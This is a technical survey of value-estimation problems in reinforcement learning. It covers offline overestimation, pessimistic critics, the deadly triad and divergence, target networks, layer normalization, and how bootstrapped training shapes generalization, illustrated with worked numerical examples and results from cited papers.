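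Pessimistic ensembles take the minimum over more critics than the two in TD3. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) interprets this as subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the critics' mean estimate. If the estimates are normally distributed, the penalty averages 1.54 standard deviations for ten critics and about 3.0 for 500. For example, if ten critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for a familiar action and 3 for an unfamiliar one, the average penalties are about 0.15 and 4.6. On a dataset from a simulated running robot, random actions received a much larger penalty than actions from the dataset.

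This works only if the critics' estimates differ outside the data. On one Hopper dataset, An and colleagues needed 500 critics for stable learning. They found that the critics' estimates often slope in the same direction around a recorded action, so all of them can assign a high value to an unrecorded one. Training the critics to have different slopes reduced the number needed to as little as a tenth.

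### Deliberately low estimates

Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual discounted returns on three Hopper datasets. The "medium" data came from a mediocre policy, and the other two datasets combined data from several policies. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual return for CQL, for CQL without the term that raises the values of the dataset's actions, for the minimum of two or twenty critics, and for BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data.

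| Dataset | CQL | CQL, lowering only | Two critics | Twenty critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.9 |
| Mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.3 |

CQL's errors are far smaller than those of the ensembles, and it also produced better policies in many tasks. With 1% of the usual data for the Atari game Q*bert, it scored 14,012, while the better of two other methods scored 384. But CQL underestimates returns by design. It also provably makes the gap between its estimates for familiar and unfamiliar actions larger than the true gap. As with the minimum of two critics, a low value may therefore mean only that an action is rare in the data.

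This caution hurts the agent when the unfamiliar action is good. If going right in C were worth 10, all four remedies would tend to steer the agent left. Too much pessimism can also worsen choices among familiar actions. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied α in CQL on a task with two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the data at α = 2, but its success rate peaked at α = 10. With still larger values, success fell and the policy came no closer to the data. They suspect that the penalty compressed all the estimates into a narrow range, which made good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

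### Whether value learning is the bottleneck

Most research on offline learning has tried to improve value estimates, and *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in them as the field's main problem. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) questioned this view in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*. An offline agent can also fail because policy extraction, the step that turns value estimates into a policy, produces a poor policy from good estimates, or because the policy doesn't generalize to the states it meets when it acts. In 15,488 runs across eight environments, they varied the data for value learning and for policy extraction separately, and combined different methods for each.

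How the policy was extracted from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. On a simulated walker, weighted imitation scored 99 with IQL's values and 94 with SARSA's. An actor trained to maximize the critic's estimate, with a penalty for departing from the data, scored 191 with IQL's values and 193 with SARSA's. The clearest exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long routes, where every extraction method scored 0 with SARSA's values and between 12 and 24 with IQL's.

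To study generalization, Park and colleagues let offline-trained agents continue to learn by acting in six tasks, and compared their actions with those of an expert. In many of the tasks, the agents' errors hardly changed on states from the dataset but fell on states they visited themselves. The errors on visited states best predicted performance. The agents seemed to have already learned about as much as they could on the dataset's states.

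These results don't show that extrapolation error is harmless. All the value-learning methods in the study train only on recorded actions, so they avoid the step that ruined the Hopper agents. The generalization test also measured errors in actions, not in value estimates. The critic did provide some useful information about new states, since shifting each action up the critic's gradient during play improved results on many tasks. But such shifts can also hurt performance. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of computing such a gradient, and the one that reached the highest estimated values produced actions unlike any in the dataset, which performed poorly.

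Later work confirms that the way a policy is extracted from the critic matters. Lin and colleagues trained an actor purely by imitation and used the critic only to choose among the actions it proposed. With an IQL critic, this raised the average success rate on 30 tasks from 47.9% to 68.5%. Even a plain Q-learning critic worked well in this role, probably because most of the actions it had to rank were similar to those in the dataset. To measure how far actors drift when trained on a critic's estimates, Lin and colleagues marked out a region that should contain 95% of an imitator's actions. The imitator's actions fell outside it 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two actors trained with a critic. The critics tended to rate actions outside the region more highly.

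But a good extraction method can't make up for poor values. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) used weighted imitation throughout and changed only how the agent learned values. On a task with a single cube, the value-learning methods' best success rates ranged from 18% to 91%. In a medium-sized maze, they ranged only from 70% to 84%, and the method that did worst on the cube task did best. Weighted imitation was often the weakest extraction method in the 2024 study, so the value-learning methods might rank differently with another extraction method.

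*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, provides the strongest evidence that value learning can still be the bottleneck. The team generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount, and removed test goals that might require generalization beyond the data. None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters helped on only some tasks.

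They traced part of the problem to the number of bootstrapping steps. In a test problem, an agent had to choose correctly between two actions in up to 4,096 successive states, and any mistake sent it back to the start. The data covered every state and action, so extrapolation from missing actions couldn't be the cause. One version of DQN bootstrapped after every step and another after every 64 steps. Their TD errors were similar, but the one-step version's value estimates had much larger errors, which grew with distance from the goal. If every target were off by 0.01 in the same direction, 4,096 backups would add up to an error of about 41, and 64 backups to 0.64. This explanation also fits the exception in the 2024 study, where the maze combined long routes with rare rewards.

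Adding up several real rewards before bootstrapping improved results on many of the robot tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that sets subgoals and another that reaches them also helped, but on different tasks, so value learning wasn't the only limit. Only methods that did both had meaningful success on all four tasks, though they didn't master them all. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) combines subgoals with blocks of k actions, and derives an error bound that grows with √(T/k) instead of T for a task of T steps. Ignoring constants, these factors are 20 and 4,000 for a task of 4,000 steps with blocks of ten actions.

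Longer steps have a drawback when the data are imperfect. If a recorded agent made a mistake within a 64-step segment, the segment's reward total includes the effect of that mistake, and the learner can't replace just that action with a better one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) keeps a critic that bootstraps after every step, so that it can still combine single actions from different episodes, and pulls its estimates towards those of a critic trained on longer blocks. On long tasks, this method often did better than either kind of critic alone.

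## Divergence when bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation combine

Some errors on the Hopper datasets, such as an overestimate of 26 trillion, are too large to come from small errors passed from state to state, because discounting limits the sum of those small errors. Estimates diverge, or grow without bound, only if updates keep enlarging the error that later updates start from.

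Value estimates can diverge when a learner combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad in their textbook. With function approximation, an update to one state can also change the estimate for the next state, and bootstrapping carries that change into the target. Off-policy data can produce many updates that raise the next state's estimate as a side effect and few that correct it.

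### Two states and one weight

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. A single weight θ determines both estimates, V(1) = θ and V(2) = 2θ, and θ = 0 gives the right answer.

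TD learning changes θ by the TD error times the rate at which the updated estimate changes with θ. That rate is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The target is γ × 2θ in both cases, because both states lead to state 2. Leaving out the step size, the changes in θ are:

update to state 1: (2γθ − θ) × 1 = (2γ − 1)θ

update to state 2: (2γθ − 2θ) × 2 = (4γ − 4)θ

If the learner updates both states equally often, the total is (6γ − 5)θ. When γ is above 5/6, this has the same sign as θ, so θ moves away from 0 from any nonzero starting point. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each round of two updates multiplies θ by 1.094, and after 100 rounds θ has grown about 8,000-fold. The update to state 1 moves V(1) towards V(2), but because the two share a weight, V(2) moves away twice as fast. The update to state 2 always pulls θ back towards 0, but only weakly when γ is close to 1.

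In this example, removing bootstrapping, off-policy data or function approximation stops the growth. If each state has its own table entry, V(2) shrinks to 0 by itself and V(1) follows. With Monte Carlo returns, both targets are 0 and the total change is −5θ, so the 6γθ comes entirely from bootstrapping. Using n real rewards before bootstrapping replaces γ with γⁿ, which makes learning stable for n ≥ 19 when γ = 0.99.

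On-policy data include each state as often as the policy visits it. An agent that starts in state 1 leaves it at once and never returns, so almost all its data come from state 2. With γ = 0.99, θ shrinks as long as there are at least 25 updates to state 2 for each update to state 1, and the agent soon passes that ratio. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) works out the opposite case, in which 99% of the data come from state 1. The average change is then about +0.97θ per update.

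Kang also gives the general proof for linear estimates, which are weighted sums of fixed features. Suppose the data follow the policy's stationary distribution, so one more step under the policy leaves the distribution of states unchanged. The targets computed from two sets of estimates differ by γ times the expected difference between the estimates at the next state, because the rewards cancel. Averaging over next states can't increase the mean squared difference, and the next states have the same distribution as the data, so the root-mean-square difference between the targets is at most γ times that between the estimates. A least-squares fit to the targets can't increase this difference, so repeated fitting converges to a single solution. With off-policy data, the next states may be rare in the data, and then the fit gives little weight to large differences there.

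Baird's 1995 counterexample, which Rawat (2026) reviews in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows that adding weights doesn't necessarily prevent divergence. Its six states form a star in which the five outer states lead to the centre and the centre leads to itself, with no rewards. The value estimates use seven weights, including one that all six states share and that counts double at the centre. These weights can represent any set of values for the six states, but the estimates still diverge if the learner updates every state equally often. This happens because five of every six updates pull an outer state's estimate towards the centre's and move the shared weight along with it.

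Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD learning converges on on-policy data when the function approximation is linear, but they also found that it can diverge with nonlinear approximation, even on such data. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into one term for off-policy data and another for the curvature of the network, either of which can make learning unstable.

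### How often deep Q-networks diverge

DQN uses all three ingredients and still learned to play many Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of it three times on each of 57 games. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded that limit.

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning targets. Estimates often grew past a million and then usually fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly when a second adjustable weight u is added, so that V(1) = θ(1 + u) and V(2) = θ(2 + u). The estimates grow at first and then converge to 0.

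The experiments varied each part of the triad. When Q-learning bootstrapped after every step, 94% of runs soft-diverged, compared with 21% when it bootstrapped after ten steps. To make the data more off-policy, van Hasselt and colleagues replayed transitions with large TD errors more often. This raised the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for Double Q-learning. Q-learning soft-diverged in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones, although the researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. The larger networks still tended to play better.

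Overestimation from maximizing over value estimates also contributed to divergence. A variant that reduced this bias, but took its target values from the network being trained, soft-diverged in 33% of runs. Taking those values from an older copy of the network lowered the rate further.

Runs with impossible value estimates usually scored poorly, but some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions correctly.

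### Self-excitation in neural networks

In the two-state example, the shared weight links the states in an obvious way. For a neural network, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, measure the link with a kernel:

k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

Here x and x′ are state-action pairs, and ∇Q(x) lists how much the estimate at x changes with each of the network's weights. The kernel measures how much the estimate at x′ changes when an update changes the estimate at x. If it is large, the two estimates move together.

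On a single transition from a pair x to the next pair x*, an update that raises Q(x) by k(x,x) times a small step also raises the target by γk(x*,x) times the same step. If γk(x*,x) is larger than k(x,x), the target rises faster than the estimate. The TD error grows, the next update is larger, and the process repeats. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. For state 1 in the example, k(x*,x) is 2 and k(x,x) is 1, so the condition is 2γ > 1.

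A dataset has many transitions, and an update to one can affect the targets of all the others. If u is the list of TD errors and η is the step size, then each round of training changes it according to

u ← (I + ηA)u, with A = γG(X*,X) − G(X,X)

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of G(X,X) are the kernel values between the recorded pairs, and those of G(X*,X) are the values between the next pairs and the recorded ones. An eigenvalue of A is the growth rate of one particular pattern of errors. If all the eigenvalues are negative (or, for complex ones, have negative real parts), the errors die out. If the largest is positive, its pattern grows and eventually dominates. For the two-state example, the eigenvalues of A are 0 and 6γ − 5, so this test gives the same threshold of 5/6 as the direct calculation.

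In experiments on offline robot tasks, raising γ made the largest eigenvalue positive, and the runs with a positive value were the ones that diverged. Yue and colleagues could also predict when a network would fail. With plain gradient descent, growing weights enlarge the kernel, so the errors grow ever faster and reach infinity after a finite number of steps. In theory, the inverse of the error size falls linearly for a two-layer network. They fitted a line to iterations 450 to 500 of one run and extended it, and it reached zero at iteration 605. When they continued training, the network's estimates and weights stopped being valid numbers at that iteration.

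The prediction depends on the policy's preferred actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values settling first. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in their experiments but couldn't explain it. Their analysis also leaves out target networks, and it doesn't cover agents that keep collecting data, because new transitions change the matrix.

The kernel also shows why unseen actions in the target are dangerous. Far from its training data, a standard network becomes almost linear, so a small change in its output near the data can cause a large change further out. In a test with two inputs, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the output at the updated point. When estimates diverged, the policy moved to actions at the edge of the allowed range, where this amplification is strong.

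### What target networks change

The usual defence is a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly and supplies the values in the training targets. DQN copies the current network at intervals, every 2,500 steps in the experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues. Many actor-critic methods instead move the copy slightly towards the current network at each update. Either way, an update no longer shifts its own target immediately.

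In the two-state example, this only slows the growth. Suppose that the copy holds the weight at θ₀ while the learner fits both states as well as it can. Both targets are 2γθ₀, and the least-squares fit is

θ = (6γ/5)θ₀

With γ = 0.99, θ therefore grows by 19% each time the learner refreshes the copy, and it again diverges when γ exceeds 5/6. Kang proves that if the learner fits the targets completely before each refresh, TD learning with a target network is equivalent to repeated regression on frozen targets. If this procedure converges, it reaches its fixed point, which may not be the true value function.

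Target networks do help in practice, as the Atari results show, and theory has begun to explain when. Lee (2026) proves in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* that linear Q-learning converges if repeated regression on frozen targets is stable enough, the step size is suitable, and the learner either refreshes the target network rarely enough or moves it slowly enough. The stability condition must hold for every sequence of policies that the maximum over actions might produce. The two-state example fails this condition when γ is above 5/6.

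Old targets also slow learning. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and recency. Its method concentrates training on transitions where the current and older networks' estimates closely match. This raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%, with less than 4% more training time.

### Layer normalization and training without a target network

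Layer normalization changes how the network generalizes. It rescales the signals within a layer so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses a version without adjustable weights:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the layer's signals, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The signals (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so an input with much larger signals no longer produces a much larger output. When Yue and colleagues added layer normalization to their two-input network, the effect of an update was greatest at the updated point and faded with distance.

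When TD3 was trained on a simulated walker without a slow-moving target network, layer normalization kept both the largest eigenvalue and the value estimates low. Penalizing large weights did not stop the divergence, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training. Batch normalization, which rescales signals using statistics from a batch of examples, kept the eigenvalue low only at first, and the estimates oscillated.

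Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the transitions from nine robot datasets, every offline method tested showed diverging values, including conservative ones. Adding layer normalization raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300, but it made little difference with the full datasets. In one large maze, a weak penalty for departing from the data let the values diverge, while a strong one kept the agent from learning a route out. With layer normalization, the agent learned stably under the weak penalty.

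These results suggest that a critic might not need a target network. Yue and colleagues removed the slow-moving target from SAC, a widely used actor-critic method, in an online test on two simulated robots. The agent's scores stayed near zero, but adding layer normalization raised them to the level of ordinary SAC. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) had earlier analyzed when Q-updates bring estimates closer together, and used that analysis to design an algorithm that needed neither target networks nor multiple critics. The algorithm's results on standard robot tasks were close to or better than the best of the time.

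Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalization combined with a penalty on large weights can make TD learning converge without a target network, even with nonlinear estimates and off-policy data. Their algorithm, PQN, also replaces the large store of past experience with many copies of the environment running in parallel. It converged on Baird's counterexample, where versions without this regularization failed. On Atari games it was competitive with Rainbow, a more complex descendant of DQN, and trained up to 50 times faster than DQN.

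*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN, applying it to Atari with a new network for processing the images. As the paper describes it, PQN is stabilized by training on λ-returns as well as by layer normalization. λ-returns blend targets that count different numbers of real rewards before bootstrapping, and range from one-step TD targets at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo returns at λ = 1. PQN's Atari results therefore don't show how much of the stability comes from normalization. The comparison on Baird's counterexample tests the regularization more directly.

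### Following the full gradient

Ordinary TD learning treats the target as a constant when it computes an update, although the target contains the same weights. Baird's residual-gradient method instead lowers the squared TD error by adjusting both the estimate and the target. In the two-state example, the change in θ becomes

−[(2γ − 1)² + 4(1 − γ)²]θ

The bracket is always positive, so θ shrinks for every γ, given a small enough step size.

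Minimizing the squared TD error can converge to the wrong values when transitions are random. Suppose that state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B then pays 1, C pays 0, and γ is 1. The true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0, but the squared TD error is smallest at ½, ¾ and ¼, even with unlimited data and a table that stores each state's value separately. Kang explains that the average squared TD error equals the squared error in the Bellman equation plus γ² times the variance of the next state's estimate. Moving the estimates for B and C closer together lowers that variance, even though nothing about B or C is uncertain. Drawing two independent next states from A would remove the bias, but that usually requires a simulator.

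Gradient TD methods avoid this bias by training extra weights to estimate the expected TD error. One of them, TDC, is nearly as fast as ordinary TD learning and provably converges with linear estimates and off-policy data. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the proof to TDC with eligibility traces, which spread each TD error over recently visited states. Gradient TD methods have been rare in deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) derives three multi-step versions for neural networks, covering learning from both stored and streaming experience.

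### Stable training can still give wrong values

Divergence is easy to notice if the range of the rewards is known. With rewards between −1 and 1, any estimate whose absolute value exceeds 1/(1 − γ) must be wrong. But estimates within this bound can be wrong too, and some ways of preventing divergence only bring estimates within the bound without making them accurate.

Truncation caps the estimates that go into the targets. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026), a target network with truncation makes linear Q-learning provably stable, up to an approximation error. That error can be large. If the cap is 100 and γ is 0.99, a positive θ in the two-state example grows until V(2) reaches the cap. Both targets are then 99, and the best fit is θ = 59.4. Training settles there, with estimates of 59.4 for the first state and 100, after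 capping, for the second, although both true values are 0.

Even without a cap, off-policy learning can converge to poor estimates. Suppose γ is 0.8, which is below the threshold for divergence, and leaving state 1 now gives a reward of 0.4. The true values are 0.4 and 0. With equal updates to both states, the average change in θ is zero when 0.4 + (6γ − 5)θ = 0, which gives θ = 2. The estimates are then 2 and 4, both within the possible range of −5 to 5. The closest fit to the true values is 0.08 and 0.16. TD errors of 1.6 and −0.8 remain, but the update doubles the second, so they cancel.

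On-policy data limit this kind of error but don't remove it. Drawing on 1997 work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, Rawat bounds the error of linear TD learning with λ-returns at (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times that of the best estimate the features allow. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for one-step targets, about 11 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for Monte Carlo returns.

Layer normalization also limits the size of the estimates. If a network normalizes its last hidden layer of n units, applies ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and takes a weighted sum, its estimate for any input is at most √n times the length of the final weight vector. For 256 units and a vector of length 1, the limit is 16. The limit also applies to states far from the training data, so estimates there can be wrong without being unusually large.

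## How bootstrapped training shapes values in unseen states

For a state outside the training data, the value estimate starts as whatever the untrained network outputs there. After that, it changes only as a side effect of updates at other states. A trained critic's estimate for a new state therefore depends on how far those updates generalize. Bootstrapping affects this generalization even when training is stable.

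### How an update at one state moves another

Researchers call this side effect interference. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it between two states x and y with the inner product of two gradients:

∇V(x) · ∇V(y)

If the estimate at x is too low by δ, a small update at x with step size α changes V(y) by about αδ times the inner product of the gradients of V at x and y with respect to the model's parameters. This inner product is the kernel from the analysis of self-excitation, applied to state values.

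Suppose the estimate is V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are features of the state and both weights start at 0. The gradient of V with respect to the weights is (f₁, f₂). The learner visits only state A, where the return is always 1, and uses a step size of 0.1.

| State | Features | Inner product with A | Change after one update | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | +0.2 | 1 |
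| B | (2, 1) | 3 | +0.3 | 1.5 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

If all four states have a true value of 1, training ends with a correct estimate for A and wrong estimates for the other three. C keeps its initial value however long training lasts, and D gets a negative value although the learner never saw a negative reward. In a lookup table, every unseen state keeps its initial value, as C does. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network needs interference to extrapolate, but may extrapolate wrongly if it has a lot.

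Interference can also help or harm the states in the training data. Bengio and colleagues determine which by multiplying the inner product by the TD errors at both states. If the result is positive, an update at x also reduces the error at y. In the example, the first update at A also raises B, which helps if B's target is 2 and hurts if it is −1. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies the same side effects under the name "churn".

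### Fixed and moving targets

TD learning and Monte Carlo learning estimate the same values, so it isn't obvious that they should generalize differently. Bengio and colleagues compared them on three Atari games, using recorded play from a well-trained agent. They trained some new networks on fixed targets: the observed returns, the trained agent's value estimates, or one-step targets computed from those estimates. They trained others with ordinary Q-learning, which computes targets from the network's own changing estimates. After each update, they measured how the TD loss had changed at moments up to 30 steps before and after those used in the update.

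With fixed targets, an update usually reduced the loss for about ten steps in either direction. With Q-learning, the reduction was more than ten times smaller and faded faster, and with two of the optimizers the loss at nearby moments rose slightly. One-step targets computed from fixed estimates use only the next step, as TD targets do, but they gave almost the same results as direct regression on the trained agent's values. The weaker effect under Q-learning therefore seems to come from targets that change with the network.

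Longer returns reduced the problem. Bengio and colleagues trained networks on λ-returns, which rely less on bootstrapping as λ approaches 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, as λ rose, the gradients at neighbouring moments became more alike, and each update reduced the loss at nearby moments more.

Bengio and colleagues' explanation concerns the signs of the TD errors. Suppose six successive states have no rewards and γ = 1. If their estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each estimate is 1 below the next, so the TD errors are all +1. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1. When interference between the states is strong, an update that raises one estimate raises them all, which is right for every state in the first sequence but wrong for about half of them in the second. Among DQN agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, those with strong interference and frequent sign changes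 scored much worse than the rest. The mathematics also suggests that opposite errors at two similar states tend to reduce the interference between them, though Bengio and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet fully understood.

These Atari tests used states from recorded play. Another experiment tested unseen situations by turning image recognition into a game. The agent saw a small window of a picture, which it could move, and had 20 steps to correctly name what the picture showed. Pictures held back from training served as new situations. Given enough training pictures, value-based agents with less interference had a larger gap between training and test performance, while ordinary image classifiers with less interference had a smaller one.

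This evidence is weaker than the Atari comparison. When the team pooled all training-set sizes, the correlation for value-based agents was too low to show a clear trend, and the number of training pictures accounted for most of the gap. Ordinary regression networks, which don't bootstrap, behaved somewhat like the value-based agents, so part of the difference may come from predicting numbers instead of classes.

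### Why detail comes before level

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to the order in which TD learning acquires the parts of a value function. Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, earning 1 on leaving state A and 0 on leaving state B, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The true values of A and B are 5.26 and 4.74, each only 0.26 from their mean of 5.

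A tabular learner starts from zeros and updates both states ten times with a step size of 0.1. Learning from full returns gives estimates of 3.43 for A and 3.09 for B, which are too low but in the right proportion. Learning by TD gives 0.71 and 0.25. TD has recovered 88% of the difference between the two true values but less than 10% of their average. Its estimate for A is almost three times its estimate for B, although A's true value is only 11% higher.

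The reason is that a TD target contains the next state's estimate. If both estimates are 1 too low, the target for each is 0.9 too low, so the learner sees only a tenth of the error. If A is 1 too low and B is 1 too high, the target for A is 0.9 too high and the learner sees an error of 1.9. In general, one can split the error into patterns that a step of the policy multiplies by a factor λ (unrelated to the λ of λ-returns). After training time t, the share of each pattern that remains is

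exp(−t(1 − γλ))

The error shrinks slowly for smooth patterns, which change little from one state to the next and have λ near 1. It shrinks fastest for patterns that flip sign at every step, which have λ = −1. With Monte Carlo returns, the remaining share of the error is exp(−t) for every pattern.

TD learning makes a neural network fit the jagged parts of the value function early, while its internal features are still forming. This is awkward because networks extend smooth patterns to new inputs much more easily than jagged ones. Lyle and colleagues tested the effect by training networks on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function. The networks fitted the value function at the training states but did badly at states in between. A second calculation showed that, when the errors are jagged, gradient steps of finite size also push the network toward weights with less interference.

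To measure the result in trained agents, they updated a network on one transition at a time and recorded the change in value at every sampled state in a matrix. A lookup table changes only the updated state's value, so its matrix is diagonal and has full rank. A network with a single weight changes all states' values in a fixed proportion, so its matrix has rank one. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose well above that of an untrained network within a few million frames, and the matrices came to resemble a lookup table's. In agents trained without reward, the rank stayed low. A high rank alone doesn't prove that updates stay local. For two states, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere has full rank, although each update moves the other state's value half as far.

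### The actor generalizes differently

Policy-gradient methods train the actor directly to make rewarding actions more likely, so it doesn't have to fit bootstrapped values. Lyle and colleagues compared actors and critics on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, after training on ten levels of each game. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game tested. Actors had the lowest at first, though some later overtook the critic. Actors and critics differ in their loss functions as well as their targets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

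Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) later found a similar split in what the networks represent. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, they compared agents with one shared network to agents with separate actor and critic networks. In Procgen, when the networks were separate, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. They also proved an upper limit on how much performance the actor loses on new levels, and this limit falls as the actor's features carry less of this information.

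Recognizing the level can help a critic predict returns during training, because some levels offer more reward than others. But the critic has no memorized total for a new level, and a resemblance to an old level may produce a wrong estimate.

### Distilling into a fresh network

If early targets cause the damage, a network that is never trained on them should generalize better. Lyle and colleagues therefore trained new networks (students) to reproduce the outputs of a finished agent (the teacher), a procedure called distillation. On four Atari games, some students learned to match the teacher's values for all actions, and others learned to match its choice of action. Both kinds were more consistent than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens. The students trained on the teacher's choice of action were the most robust, and they matched or nearly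 matched its score in three of the games.

On Procgen, they distilled only the policy. The students did clearly better than their teachers on new levels in five games, including Bigfish and Climber, and the gap between training and test performance was never larger than the teacher's. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for this kind of distillation under certain assumptions. The bound supports training several students on as much varied data from the training environments as possible. They add that the reasons for the improvement are still not entirely clear.

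None of these tests measured whether distilled values were more accurate in new states. Distillation can smooth the teacher's values, but it adds no new evidence for correcting them. If a critic still assigns 10, 9 and 8.1 to the corridor after the reward is gone, a student that copies it perfectly will too.

The quality of its training targets also limits how well a critic generalizes. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained an extra critic to copy the targets of a main critic that was still learning. When the main critic was narrow, even a wide extra critic had high error on held-out data, but when the main critic was wide, narrower extra critics did quite well.

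### Near the data and far from it

These findings seem to contradict the work on divergence, in which an update changed the value estimates for distant inputs too much, but the experiments tested different inputs and different networks.

| Finding | States compared | Networks | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning updates help neighbours little (Bengio and colleagues) | Up to 30 steps apart in recorded Atari play | Deep Q-networks | From soon after the start |
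| Updates resemble a table's (Lyle and colleagues) | States sampled from the agent's experience | Deep Q-networks on Atari, critics on Procgen | Develops in the first few million frames |
| Updates grow stronger with distance (Yue and colleagues) | Points far outside the data, such as extreme actions | ReLU networks without layer normalization | Offline, after the preferred actions settle |

The same network can learn separate values for two similar screens and still change its estimates sharply, after an update, for states far from all its data. Yue and colleagues attribute these distant changes to the network's architecture, whereas the weak influence of familiar states on each other's values comes largely from training.

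The two problems are also connected, because weak interference makes divergence less likely but also means that less of what the critic learned in training carries over to new states. Which problem matters more depends on the kind of novelty. A new arrangement of familiar objects is closer to the Atari and Procgen tests, while a motor command much stronger than any in the data is closer to Yue and colleagues' case.

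### Larger networks and other losses

The early experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Fu and colleagues trained critics 256 to 4,096 units wide on simulated robots and measured the TD error on transitions held back from training. Wider critics had lower errors on both training and held-out data. In the narrow ones, larger batches reduced the training error but often raised the held-out error. Their explanation is that a small network has to reuse the same features for unrelated states, so fitting some targets worsens the fit to others. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reproduced the harm from large batches.

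This result complicates the idea that more interference means better generalization, because here separating the states helped. It also has a narrower scope than the Procgen tests. The held-out transitions came from the same distribution as the training data, and a low TD error doesn't guarantee accurate values.

Changing the loss function may also help. *Stop Regressing* (2024) divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each bin, as a classifier would. The value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. Probes on the networks' internal features showed that this training produced better representations than regression. An earlier study of ordinary supervised regression found no such benefit, so the advantage may be specific to TD learning.

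Other recent work supports the view that moving targets cause the problem. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) compares standard critics with critics that compute a value in several small steps. The two kinds of critic learned different internal features when trained on ordinary TD targets, but not when trained on Monte Carlo returns or SARSA targets. Since SARSA also bootstraps, bootstrapping alone can't explain the difference. The paper suggests that the difference depends on how much the targets change during training. They change less with SARSA, especially in the later stages.

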